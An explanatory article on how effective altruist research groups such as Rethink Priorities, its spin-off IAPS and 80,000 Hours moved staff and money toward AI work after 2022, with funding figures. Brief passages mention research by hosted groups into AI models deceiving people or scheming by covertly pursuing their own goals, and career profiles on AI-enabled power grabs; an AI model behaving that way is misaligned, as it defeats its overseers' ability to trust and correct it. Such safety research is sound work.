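# How effective altruist research organizations shifted to AI after 2022

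## What these organizations did before they turned to AI

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It took shape around 2010, and its founders included the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The organizations that grew up around it outside the universities mainly compared charities, careers and grants to find which would help most. After 2022, many of them moved staff, money and research to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly AI governance, which is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. Some started AI teams, while others narrowed their missions or changed their names.

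The movement sorts the world's problems into cause areas, broad categories that donors and managers treat as single units when they divide money and staff. *Doing Prioritization Better* (2025), by the Worldview Investigations Team at the research group Rethink Priorities, lists the usual three as global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. The last includes engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI systems that escape human control. Funders often call their work on such risks "longtermist", after the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously. Budgets from 2022 therefore tended to combine AI with biosecurity in a longtermist total, which makes it hard to tell how much went to AI alone.

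People in the movement disagree about whether the three areas can be compared on a single scale. Many think the areas reflect different values. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025) said it spread its funding across all three because it was uncertain which values are right. If this view is correct, the choice to move a dollar from caged hens to AI depends partly on values, and better cost estimates could not settle it.

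Four kinds of organization recur in the cases.

- **Research groups** answer questions for people with money or influence. Rethink Priorities worked on about 60 research pieces in 2022 and did roughly a third of them on commission, with Open Philanthropy as its main client.
- **Career advisers** tell people which jobs would do the most good. 80,000 Hours, the best known, ranks problems, publishes articles about them, advises readers and runs a job board.
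- **Donor advisers**, such as Longview Philanthropy, help wealthy people choose what to support. The donor keeps the final decision.
- **Pooled funds** collect gifts from many donors and let fund managers pick the grants. EA Funds runs four: one each for global health, animal welfare and the long-term future, and one for the movement's own infrastructure.

Large grantmakers backed all of these organizations, above all Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Some well-known groups had only ever covered one cause. GiveWell evaluates global health charities, and Animal Charity Evaluators evaluates animal charities.

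### Three kinds of prioritization

*Cause prioritization* ranks whole cause areas, such as global health and AI risk. *Within-cause prioritization* ranks projects within one cause area, such as malaria nets and malaria vaccines. *Cross-cause prioritization* ranks specific projects or funds from different cause areas on one scale, for example malaria nets against a project to prevent pandemics.

The best-known method of cause prioritization scores each problem on its importance, its tractability (how much progress extra work would make) and its neglectedness (how little others are already doing about it). 80,000 Hours applied it to ten areas in 2016. According to the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, an area that scored two points higher than another was ten times as promising. AI risk came first, rated more than a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, which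 came last. Readers could take a quiz to see how the ranking changed under other assumptions.

Scores for whole causes are fragile, so even a gap that size may not settle the matter. *Doing Prioritization Better* objects that people judge the tractability of an entire cause by rules of thumb, without looking at particular projects. A cause can then score very high even if it has few projects ready for funding and few experienced people to run them. Global health, by contrast, has proven charities and supply chains for bed nets.

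Comparing options within one cause is easier than comparing causes, because analysts can run trials and measure results in one unit, such as years of healthy life. The weakness is that researchers working within a cause have no reason to consider others. A health specialist may spend years comparing bed nets with vaccines and never ask whether the money would do more good if spent on animals.

Cross-cause work addresses the question donors face, and it is the hardest of the three because it needs exchange rates between unlike goods. For example, a project that cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Including future generations can raise that figure by many orders of magnitude, while doubts that anyone can estimate so small a change in risk may reduce it to almost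 nothing. Comparing people with chickens or shrimp requires another contestable exchange rate, based on the moral weight of each species. Small changes in these assumptions can reverse a ranking.

An organization that commits itself to AI still ranks AI projects against each other, but it stops comparing them with work on other causes. By 2025, nearly nine-tenths of the prioritization staff that Rethink Priorities counted at ten organizations were already working on priorities within a single cause.

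### Money and people before the shift

The best baseline is 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). In it, the organization's co-founder Benjamin Todd estimated how the movement divided about $416 million a year and the efforts of some 2,300 highly engaged people among issues in 2019. He compared the result with the allocation that attendees at a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders said they would prefer.

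| Cause area | Funding, 2019 | Highly engaged people, 2019 | Money and labour combined | Leaders' preferred share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 44% | 6% | 30% | 9% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| AI | 10% | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 8% | 9% |

Todd called the numbers extremely rough. The combined column values a year of anyone's work at $100,000, which is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten, and many of the people at the 2020 meeting worked for longtermist organizations. Still, global health had the most money, largely because GiveWell brought in donors who would not have funded other causes. AI had three times global health's share of the most committed people. The leaders who answered wanted AI's share of resources to double, two years before ChatGPT was released.

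Ordinary effective altruists were also shifting towards AI, though more slowly. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that global health and poverty dominated the movement's early surveys. In the survey of November and December 2022, respondents gave global poverty and AI risk roughly equal top priority, and the more engaged respondents favoured AI.

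Most funding had still gone to causes other than AI by then. *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of public grant records, found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health, and projected that animal charities would receive around 5% of the 2022 total. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (2023) reported that roughly 70% of all Open Philanthropy funding through 2022 had gone to global health and wellbeing, a portfolio that includes farm animals, and 30% to longtermist areas.

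Rethink Priorities was a fairly typical multi-cause organization in 2022. Its researchers spent 36% of their time that year on animal welfare, 36% on longtermism, 17% on global health and 10% on surveys and studies of the movement. In its review of the year, the organization defended working on several areas. Its leaders were very unsure which area mattered most, expected diminishing returns from concentrating on one, and noted that much of the money and talent in one area could not move to another. They concluded that doing good research in several areas might be easier than working out which one to specialize in. This argument rests on uncertainty, so it is weaker for anyone who becomes confident that one problem matters far more than the others.

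### November 2022

Two events in one month changed these organizations' circumstances. The first was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He said that effective altruism had led him into finance so that he could earn money to give away, and early in 2022 estimates put his wealth at $24 billion. In February the FTX Future Fund, one of several channels for his giving, announced that it would spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, about a quarter of what Open Philanthropy recommended across all its causes in all of 2022. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) listed awards including $15 million for Longview and $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement.

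In early November 2022, customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars from FTX, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's team had resigned the night before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, Fortune (2022) reported. The field was small enough for one donor's failure to disrupt it. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) put the annual giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the Tuna and Moskovitz foundation, at about $700 million. By comparison, the Hewlett Foundation alone paid out $529 million in 2021.

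FTX money had gone mostly to longtermist work, so most of the loss fell on that work. Open Philanthropy now had applicants who had lost FTX funding as well as its own, and it had less to spend because falling share prices had cut its available assets by almost half during 2022. It paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of the movement. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, described the review that followed in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023). Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders, and sorted them into tiers. They then asked how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. At a 5% real return, the capital would last 20 years if it spent about 8% of the starting amount each year, and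 50 years if it spent about 5.5%.

Open Philanthropy set its cut-off to fund everything in the top four tiers and some of the fifth. Only 40% to 70% of its recent longtermist grants, by value, would have met this cut-off, and Karnofsky's best guess was 55%. He still expected total longtermist funding to stay level or grow, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

Small donors also gave less, but most of the decline came before FTX failed. Gifts through EA Funds in the first nine months of 2023 were 23% below the same months of 2022 and 57% below those of 2021.

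The collapse of FTX directly made money for AI work scarcer, so it should not be read as a push towards AI. Its more lasting effect was probably to give Open Philanthropy's judgement more weight, because longtermist organizations had lost their main alternative funder.

The second event came on 30 November, when the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free. The technology was not especially new. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of an earlier model, InstructGPT, and built it on a model that had finished training early that year. Its popularity was unexpected. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

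For groups that already ranked AI near the top, ChatGPT made an old concern much easier to explain to donors, recruits and officials. The leaders' preferences in 2020 show that the concern predated ChatGPT, and Rethink Priorities had expanded into AI governance earlier in 2022. The launch may well have sped up the shift and brought in organizations that would otherwise have held back, but the shift had already begun.

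### How to recognize a pivot

A pivot here means a lasting shift from several causes to AI. It can show up in an organization's staff, budget, research agenda or stated mission. These do not always change together, and any one of them can be misleading.

Staff numbers are the most concrete of the four measures, provided they are in full-time equivalents, which convert part-time work into full-time jobs. Raw headcounts can overstate a team's size. The longtermism department at Rethink Priorities grew from three people to 19 during 2022, but the 19 included temporary fellows and contractors. Measured by staff, the organization had moved a long way towards longtermist work, but its mission stayed as broad as before and it was also expanding in global health.

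Budgets vary more from year to year. Open Philanthropy often makes grants that cover three years or more, so a single large grant can look like a change of direction. Todd averaged its figures over 2017 to 2019 for this reason. Donors can also restrict a gift to one project. If restricted funding doubles a group's AI budget, the group may not have decided anything about its other causes, although the practical result can be much the same as if it had.

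The research agenda reveals more about an organization's intentions, but outsiders see only part of it. Rethink Priorities left much of its 2022 commissioned work unpublished, particularly in AI governance and global health, so a count of its public reports would understate its work in both areas. Rankings of problems can also mislead, since 80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016 but went on recommending other problems for years.

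A mission statement is the easiest of the four to check and to rewrite. An organization can adopt a new one long after its staff made the change it describes, or when that change has barely begun.

Legal structure also complicates the count. Several of these organizations practised fiscal sponsorship, in which one charity provides a project's legal home, accounts and operations. The staff of a sponsored AI project may be included in the host's AI total. When the project becomes a legally separate organization, known as a spin-out, the host looks less focused on AI, though nobody has changed jobs.

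## Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 because they thought too few organizations did the careful comparative research that donors needed. Under them as co-chief executives, it grew from a two-person research team into an international organization with more than 60 staff. It also built up an AI policy team, named it the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and prepared to spin it off. Rethink Priorities itself still works on several causes.

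### Growth before the split

Research on animals was the largest item in Rethink Priorities' early plans. In its appeal for 2021, the organization hoped to raise $1.57 million, including $757,000 for research on animals and $503,000 for longtermist research. Most of the rest was for studying and building the effective altruism movement. Donors could restrict their gifts to one area, so their interests partly determined the balance between causes from the start.

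Rethink Priorities spent about $7.5 million in 2022 and hired 32 people, bringing it to 58 permanent staff. Its AI Governance and Strategy team was part of the fast-growing longtermism department. In November 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that it would end the year with 72 permanent staff (about 70 full-time equivalents) and total spending of about $11.4 million. The amounts below are its published percentages of that spending total.

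| Area | Share of 2023 spending | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 29% | $3.3 million |
| AI | 23% | $2.6 million |
| Global health and development | 16% | $1.8 million |
| Worldview Investigations | 11% | $1.3 million |
| Existential security | 10% | $1.1 million |
| Surveys and data analysis | 9% | $1.0 million |

Worldview Investigations is a team of philosophers and quantitative researchers who study questions relevant to several causes, such as how to compare the welfare of different species. Existential security means protection against human extinction and other catastrophes from which humanity could not recover.

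The 2023 figures show no sign that AI's share of Rethink Priorities' work grew after ChatGPT appeared. AI and existential security together took 33% of spending that year, while researchers had spent 36% of their time on longtermist work in 2022. The small drop means little because one figure measures money and the other measures time. The amount of AI work probably did rise, because the organization's total spending grew by about half in a year.

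### A think tank with its own name

In autumn 2023 the AI Governance and Strategy team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* gave its mission as reducing the risks from developing and deploying advanced AI. IAPS planned to do this by producing research with concrete recommendations and by improving coordination and recruitment in AI governance. It had staff in San Francisco, Washington, London and Oxford.

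The institute started with three teams. The first worked on American standards, regulations and legislation. Among other things, it studied how an agency for regulating advanced AI should operate and looked for lessons in how governments regulate other industries. The second worked on compute governance, which means using control over specialized chips and data centres to influence how companies develop AI. It first studied the effects of US export controls on chips and whether the government could feasibly change the controls or enforce them better. The third, on international governance and China, examined possible international regimes for the most capable AI systems and China's relations with the West over AI.

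Rethink Priorities created the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) from staff it already employed, without closing another program. The launch gave the team an identity that suited its audience, since an official who wants advice on chip exports may find it odd that the adviser's colleagues study shrimp. This is a guess at the motive, but it would help explain why the team took a new name two years before the two organizations expected to separate legally.

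In late 2023, Rethink Priorities was short of flexible money. It told supporters that it had a significant funding gap even after counting what it expected from its major funders, and it presented its appeal as a fight to survive as an intellectually independent organization (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) shows that at the end of 2023 it held $13.9 million that donors had restricted by purpose or time and less than $1 million that it could spend freely.

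Within months, IAPS received two large grants of its own from Open Philanthropy. The first, *Institute for AI Policy Strategy General Support*, provided $2,916,898, apparently in January 2024, for salaries and other operating costs. The second, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024* (2024), added $828,049 for the same purposes. The grants totaled about $3.7 million, enough for roughly 17 months of AI work at Rethink Priorities' 2023 spending rate.

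By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024) provided a combined $2.1 million for five research programs and IAPS. Open Philanthropy also paid Rethink Priorities for commissioned research, so these grants are only part of its support. But they show that Open Philanthropy was willing to earmark money for AI instead of giving Rethink Priorities a single sum to divide among causes.

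Longterm Wiki's grant database entry *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists $572,000 for the institute in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk. Of that, $300,000 was matching funding. Rethink Priorities received the money on the institute's behalf.

### A founder moves to AI

In 2024 Davis became sole chief executive of Rethink Priorities, and Wildeford stayed there to work on AI projects while continuing as Chief Advisory Executive of IAPS. The announcement of this change is undated, but Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists Wildeford, under the surname Hurford, as co-chief executive for part of 2024.

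Rethink Priorities attributed the change to discussions about its future growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. These reasons fit a founder who had come to care most about one cause while the organization wanted to keep working on several. With Davis in sole charge, it could do that without asking Wildeford to stay a generalist.

### Has IAPS legally separated?

In November 2025, Rethink Priorities described the spin-out of IAPS as upcoming and expected it to become a fully separate entity in 2026. But when a reader of the same plans remarked that the AI team had already spun out, Rethink Priorities replied that this was roughly correct. People probably used "spin-out" for both the launch under a new name in 2023 and the planned legal separation.

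IAPS had probably not legally separated from Rethink Priorities by April 2026. Its *Governance* page, which may have been out of date, still described it as a fiscally sponsored project, with Rethink Priorities' operations department handling its administration and Rethink Priorities' board overseeing it. Neither organization appears to have announced a completed separation since, so as of December 2026 the legal spin-out was planned but unconfirmed.

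By then IAPS already had its own leadership. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* names Jennifer Marron as executive director in March 2026. A separate legal identity would mainly give IAPS its own board and responsibility for its own payroll, accounts and compliance. IAPS defines its intellectual independence largely by its funding sources. It accepts funding only from nonprofit philanthropic organizations and individual donors, and refuses any that it thinks could compromise that independence.

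The reader also asked why the two groups were separating. Rethink Priorities answered that, among other reasons, both sides expected to have more impact apart and needed different kinds of operational support. It gave no details, which makes the claim about impact hard to assess. Rethink Priorities also said that preparing the spin-out, together with changing US compliance rules, had put extra demands on its operations in 2025.

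Its explanation doesn't suggest that either side thought the other's work unimportant. Separation lets each group specialize, but it also makes causes harder to compare, because staff at the multi-cause organization can no longer consult their former AI policy colleagues as easily when weighing an AI project against a health or animal project.

### What IAPS produces

IAPS has focused more on national security since its launch and now describes its field as the intersection of AI policy and national security. The featured publications in its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* include a memo on closing gaps in the export rules for advanced American chips and in their enforcement. Another memo sets out a broader set of policies for the most capable AI models.

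IAPS has also published a strategy it calls differential automation. It expects AI systems to do a growing amount of research and development, but safety and security may get little of that work if developers leave its direction to the market. IAPS therefore proposes steering an effective share of the automated work towards security-critical projects.

Training is the other large part of the institute's work. Its AI Policy Fellowship accepted 29 of more than 5,600 applicants for its autumn 2025 program in Washington, according to Longterm Wiki. Former fellows have gone to the research organization RAND, the Institute for Progress and the Center for Health Security. These placements can extend IAPS's influence on AI policy beyond what its own staff write, though such a selective program may often recruit people who would have found policy jobs anyway.

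### What the budgets include

Rethink Priorities spent about $11.4 million in 2023, before the split, and its *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025) estimates departmental expenses for 2025 at $5.75 million. The two totals cover different things, so they don't show that spending fell by half.

| Figure | Includes IAPS? | Includes sponsored projects? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: about $11.4 million, estimated in November | Yes | Probably not |
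| 2023: $14.3 million, audited | Yes | Yes, where Rethink Priorities controls the funds |
| 2024: $20.4 million, audited | Yes | Yes, where Rethink Priorities controls the funds |
| 2025: $5.75 million, estimated departmental expenses | No | No |
| 2026: $7.5 million, core budget | No | No |

Rethink Priorities counts a project it fiscally sponsors as one of its own programs when it has variance power, meaning that it legally owns the money donors give to the project and has the final say over its use. Its audited totals therefore include the project's income and spending. This probably explains most of the $2.9 million difference between its own estimate for 2023 and the audited total.

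The 2024 total is even harder to interpret. It includes $3.5 million in grants to other nonprofits, up from almost nothing in 2023. Rethink Priorities also reported $6.4 million in direct costs for the projects it supported. Subtracting those costs leaves about $14 million, or closer to $10.5 million if the grants were separate from those costs and are subtracted too. Rethink Priorities and IAPS together therefore probably spent an amount not far from the $11.4 million of 2023, even though the audited total rose by 42%.

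The two highest-paid people on the 2024 tax return worked at sponsored AI groups, one as an associate director at Epoch and the other as head of AI governance at Apollo Research. Each earned more than Davis, who ran the organization.

The estimate of $5.75 million for 2025 leaves out IAPS, the sponsored projects and the staff who support them, the fundraising team, and a new team that works across departments. A fairer comparison is between the 2023 figures without AI and existential security, about $7.4 million, and the 2026 core budget of $7.5 million, which assumes no growth. By this measure, the rest of Rethink Priorities stayed about the same size in cash terms and shrank somewhat after inflation. The comparison is approximate because Rethink Priorities may have divided its overheads differently in the two years.

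In the 2025 estimate, animal welfare was the largest research department at $1.6 million. Global health cost about $1 million, Worldview Investigations $825,000, and surveys and data analysis $355,000. A new AI Strategy team was only $25,000, since most of the AI work was at IAPS and the sponsored projects.

### The AI groups it hosted

IAPS began as a department of Rethink Priorities, which also supported AI organizations that other people had started. Its Special Projects team offers them fiscal sponsorship and help with hiring, finance and events. These services can matter as much as a grant to a small research group. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, said sponsorship had allowed it to hire quickly and had kept his visa in place.

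In 2024 Rethink Priorities supported ten projects, which had 39 staff between them at the end of the year. Three worked squarely on AI:

- **Epoch** studies trends in AI, such as the growth of computing power.
- **Apollo Research** tests advanced models for deception and for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own.
- **The Vista Institute for AI Policy** brings together people who work on law and AI policy.

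The Existential Risk Alliance, an earlier project that trained researchers, was no longer on the list. Several of the other projects were unrelated to AI. Two concerned insects, and Consultants for Impact helps management consultants move into jobs where they can do more good.

At the end of 2024, four AI balances made up 54% of Rethink Priorities' $10.4 million in restricted funds, compared with 15% for animal welfare. Apollo had $1.9 million, Epoch $1.4 million and Vista about $0.8 million. Another $1.5 million was listed under AI governance and strategy, presumably for IAPS.

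Rethink Priorities held much more money for AI than for animal welfare, but donors had given most of the AI money to groups with their own leaders and research plans. Among the core programs alone, animal welfare held slightly more than AI governance. These balances are also from a single day, so they depend heavily on when grants arrived.

Helping AI groups grow through sponsorship need not reduce the budgets for animal or global health research either. The sponsored projects pay fees, which Rethink Priorities says make the program self-financing, though managers still have to spend time on the projects.

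Rethink Priorities shifted towards AI most clearly in the organizations it chose to host. By late 2025 it no longer listed Epoch among its projects, though it still listed Apollo. Truthful AI, which studies deception and misbehaviour in language models, had joined from another fiscal sponsor. The Centre for AI Security and Access, a new group that works on sharing AI's benefits more widely without weakening security, had also joined. The Special Projects team planned to take on more projects in 2026, mainly ones that reduce risks from AI.

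### The end of the longtermism department

The rest of the old longtermism department ended less visibly. In 2023 existential security work still cost about $1.1 million a year, and Open Philanthropy named it as one of the programs its general grant for 2024 would support. At the end of 2024 Rethink Priorities held $331,000 for longtermism research. By November 2025 it listed neither longtermism nor existential security among the departments it was raising money for.

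Rethink Priorities no longer had a research department whose main subject was catastrophic risk in general, although the notes to its 2024 accounts still list global catastrophic risks as one of its areas, and it continued to compare longtermist projects with other options. For comparisons between causes, the loss of that department may matter more than the departure of AI policy staff, because donors who want to weigh pandemic prevention against AI safety need researchers who know both fields.

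### Starting again on AI

While preparing to separate from IAPS, Rethink Priorities began new AI work. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, Greig and colleagues, 2025) announced an AI Strategy team and an AI Cognition Initiative. The reader who asked about the spin-out also wondered why an organization would restart a team it had just let go.

Rethink Priorities replied that IAPS concentrates on AI policy in Washington, which leaves plenty of other AI work to do. It thought its advantages might lie in starting new groups and exploring new research questions about the transition to powerful AI. The AI Strategy team would look for gaps in AI safety and governance, advise people making strategic choices, and test or launch projects to fill those gaps.

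Regaining access to AI funders after losing its main AI program seems unlikely to have been Rethink Priorities' main reason for creating the team, because the team's budget was small. It needed $270,000 for a basic version and $525,000 to operate at full scale. The larger figure was less than 6% of the $9.3 million that Rethink Priorities said it could use productively in 2026. The team's predecessor, which was about the size of IAPS, had cost about $2.6 million in 2023. The small budget also meant that the team could have only a handful of staff, which is few for such a broad remit.

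The AI Cognition Initiative grew out of Worldview Investigations, which had spent years estimating how much the experiences of animals such as chickens and shrimp should count. In 2025 the team developed a Digital Consciousness Model, which combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally. Rethink Priorities reported that New York University's Center for Minds, Ethics, and Policy hosted a workshop on the project with experts from AI companies, universities and nonprofits. The team also estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050.

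IAPS treats AI mainly as a source of danger that governments need to manage, while the cognition work asks whether AI systems could have welfare that donors ought to weigh alongside that of people and animals. If they could, anyone comparing causes would need another disputable estimate, of how much AI welfare counts relative to human and animal welfare. The initiative can therefore support research across causes, even though a count of AI projects would include it.

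The funding request for Worldview Investigations follows the same pattern. The team said it could use up to $2 million more by the end of 2026, including $825,000 to expand its cross-cause work and $130,000 to study how law and society should respond if AI systems became conscious.

### How the other departments kept going

Global health and animal welfare work survived at Rethink Priorities partly because each had its own sources of income. The global health team worked mostly as a consultancy in 2025. It completed 12 commissioned projects for clients including the Gates and Packard Foundations, and planned for a team of eight in 2026. Clients chose most of the team's questions, and independent research took up only 5% to 10% of its time.

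Animal welfare relied more on earmarked gifts. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $915,000 on shrimp, insects and other invertebrates through the end of 2026, all from money donors had given for that purpose. It didn't plan to spend unrestricted money on work specifically about invertebrates, because it had little of this money, needed to keep reserves and had to consider what several of its main unrestricted donors wanted. This arrangement allows research on an unusual cause to continue even while AI attracts larger grants, but it leaves the organization little room to move money when its researchers change their minds about what matters most.

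These departments have meanwhile added AI to their agendas. The global health team proposed research on how advances in AI could affect health in poorer countries. The animal welfare team began studying AI's effects on fish farming and offered a $30,000 project on whether AI could make alternatives to meat more competitive. These projects are not a pivot, because they are still meant to help animals and people in poorer countries, but they show how far AI has changed the questions that researchers in other fields ask.

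Job titles require the same care. In August 2026 Rethink Priorities advertised for an AI Integration Lead to find out where AI tools could reliably help its own research and operations, a job that had little to do with AI governance. At the same time it was looking for a new director of global health and had just coordinated an estimate that five groups working on wild animal welfare could use between $3.2 million and $8.2 million in 2027.

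For 2027, Rethink Priorities plans to expand its core teams in global health, animal welfare and Worldview Investigations. It wants them to take on emerging priorities across causes, including problems that powerful AI creates. The plan's short summary does not mention the AI Strategy team.

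## 80,000 Hours: a career adviser that narrowed its mission to AGI

In March 2025, the career adviser 80,000 Hours turned almost all its new work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It kept its name, website and staff. Rethink Priorities, by contrast, gave its AI policy team a separate name and kept working on several causes.

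The organization is named after the rough number of hours in a career. Besides its problem rankings and job board, it offered a career guide, a podcast of long interviews, free one-to-one advice calls, and a headhunting service that sent hiring managers lists of promising candidates. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) counted 6.6 million website visits, about 5,500 published vacancies and 1,317 advice calls in 2024. In the effective altruism movement's 2024 survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, more than for any other factor, so a change in its direction could affect recruitment to every cause.

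80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but only some of its services had followed the ranking. Advisers already favoured applicants who wanted to reduce risks from AI, and the headhunters concentrated on AI because they lacked the capacity to cover more. But only about 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 focused on AI. In October 2024 it had revised its rankings of factory farming and climate change. One critic of the later shift to AGI had seen the organization's recent ranking changes as a welcome move away from focusing only on the long-term future.

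### The announcement

Niel Bowerman, chief executive since January 2024, announced the new strategy on 20 March 2025 in a post on the movement's online forum, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms around AGI, so people who entered the field soon could still shape them. 80,000 Hours believed it could bring more such people in.

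Part of the evidence for 2030 was a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus. David Mathers, a forum user, objected that an AI system could meet that question's criteria by passing some coding and knowledge tests and assembling a complicated model car, and still be far from able to replace any office worker. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. Internally, 80,000 Hours set a lower bar for AGI than many people have in mind. It used a Google DeepMind definition, under which AGI performs as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

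80,000 Hours set four goals for 2025. The first was to develop deeper views on the biggest risks from advanced AI and how to reduce them. The second was to explain to the public why and how to help. The third was to connect users with useful jobs in the field through more headhunting, direct outreach and a reworked job board. The fourth was to build a faster culture, automate more and hire more staff, particularly to produce articles, podcasts and videos.

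Staff would judge any new piece of work by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely it related to AI. An article on engineered pandemics could qualify if AI makes them more likely, and so could a podcast interview with a guest who has no connection to AI but brings in a large audience. 80,000 Hours said it had no precise answers for such cases, but it told readers to expect no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. It would also do little or no research into careers in other causes, and less work to build the effective altruism movement.

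### What each program kept and gave up

Programs changed more when covering other causes took more away from their work on AI. The website and the podcast changed the most, because a writer who spends time on global health can't spend it on AI. Adding a global health vacancy to the job board takes little away from the AI vacancies.

80,000 Hours kept its old articles on its website but gave less promotion to those on causes other than AI. It added a section on AI and new profiles of AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of their future bit by bit. In November 2026 the site's menu still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems. The menu also had a separate section on AI careers and a link explaining the focus on AI. A visitor could easily take the organization for a multi-cause adviser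 with a strong preference for AI, and its collection of older articles still fit that description.

80,000 Hours kept its career guide largely intact, partly because a new edition was nearly ready and already had a book deal. Penguin Random House was scheduled to publish it in May 2026, with two added chapters on AI, one of which explains why 80,000 Hours considers AI the most pressing issue facing society. In April 2025 Bowerman said the website would still send new visitors to the guide first, and that the guide would still teach general principles for choosing a career, though AI might appear earlier in it.

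About 40% of the podcast's main episodes had covered AI in the two years before the shift, and the team expected to raise that to about 80%. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, said the old share did not match the team's sense of urgency. She was sorry to do fewer interviews on subjects like invertebrate welfare and global health, but the podcast would still do some. 80,000 Hours did not report the share it reached in its later reviews.

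The job board kept listing jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but staff applied a higher bar to them. Staff automated more of the selection in these areas and relied on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, so they could miss jobs at less established groups. They still considered biosecurity, nuclear security and building the effective altruism movement relevant to a world that might soon have AGI.

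Advice calls changed less, because advisers had been selecting for interest in AI for years. They would still speak to people considering any of the organization's top problems, including animal welfare, but they became more selective about applicants interested mainly in problems other than AI. They also began contacting people who had not applied but could contribute to AI safety soon.

80,000 Hours paused its headhunting service in 2021 because advising looked more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because powerful AI seemed closer, which made programs that work quickly more attractive. After the shift to AGI, staff used language models to cut the human work in a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. By the end of 2025, they had partly reversed this and were putting more effort into AI-assisted human searches, because they thought a few excellent searches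 for top organizations were worth more than many good ones.

80,000 Hours made one large addition, a video program it had decided on in mid-2024, before the announcement. In July 2025 it launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel about AI risk.

### A separate brand for AI

The announcement had 228 votes on the forum. The most popular comment, with 185 votes, came from a user called Rockwell, who found the new direction valuable but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organization. Rockwell wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AI work under a different name and keep at least a lean version of the multi-cause service. Rockwell doubted that smaller projects could replace the old service in the short term, because it had thirteen years of refinement, ranked well in search results and had earned people's trust.

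Cody Fenwick, replying for the staff, said they had considered a separate AI website and might still build one. They found it harder to decide what to do with their existing staff and website, because the site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. Arden Koehler, who leads the web program, leaned against a second site because building it and finding an audience would take time. When another user asked whether the non-AI work could be spun out instead, Fenwick said no part of the organization had a separate focus that could be split off.

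If AGI may arrive within a few years, 80,000 Hours doesn't have time to build a new brand, but nobody else has time to build a new general career service either. Jakob Lohmar, a commenter, argued that the movement needs one organization that advises across causes and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that the same argument works for AI, because the movement also needs a strong AI career service right away and perhaps only 80,000 Hours could provide one quickly. The choice therefore depends on which gap somebody else could fill sooner. In their replies, the staff mainly discussed the value of their AI work and said less about this question.

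There was also a practical reason to change the existing organization. Another commenter, calebp, had the impression that its staff had increasingly wanted to work on AI for some time. If the senior staff had left to found an AI group, 80,000 Hours would have kept its brand but lost much of the team that made the brand valuable.

### The loss of an entry point

A second group of critics worried about losing people who would have joined the movement through other causes. One of them, zdgroff, works on AI full time and leaned towards AI as the top priority, but thought that central organizations should not commit to one cause. He cited a survey in which about 30% of people in the movement said they would not have got involved without its focus on their top cause.

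Romain Barbe, who managed the French translation of the career guide, gave himself as an example. He found effective altruism while looking for ways to do good with his career, and thought he would have skipped a website about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave the largest share of his donations to AI. His is only one case, so it doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that a narrower website could lose some future AI workers and donors as well as people committed to other causes.

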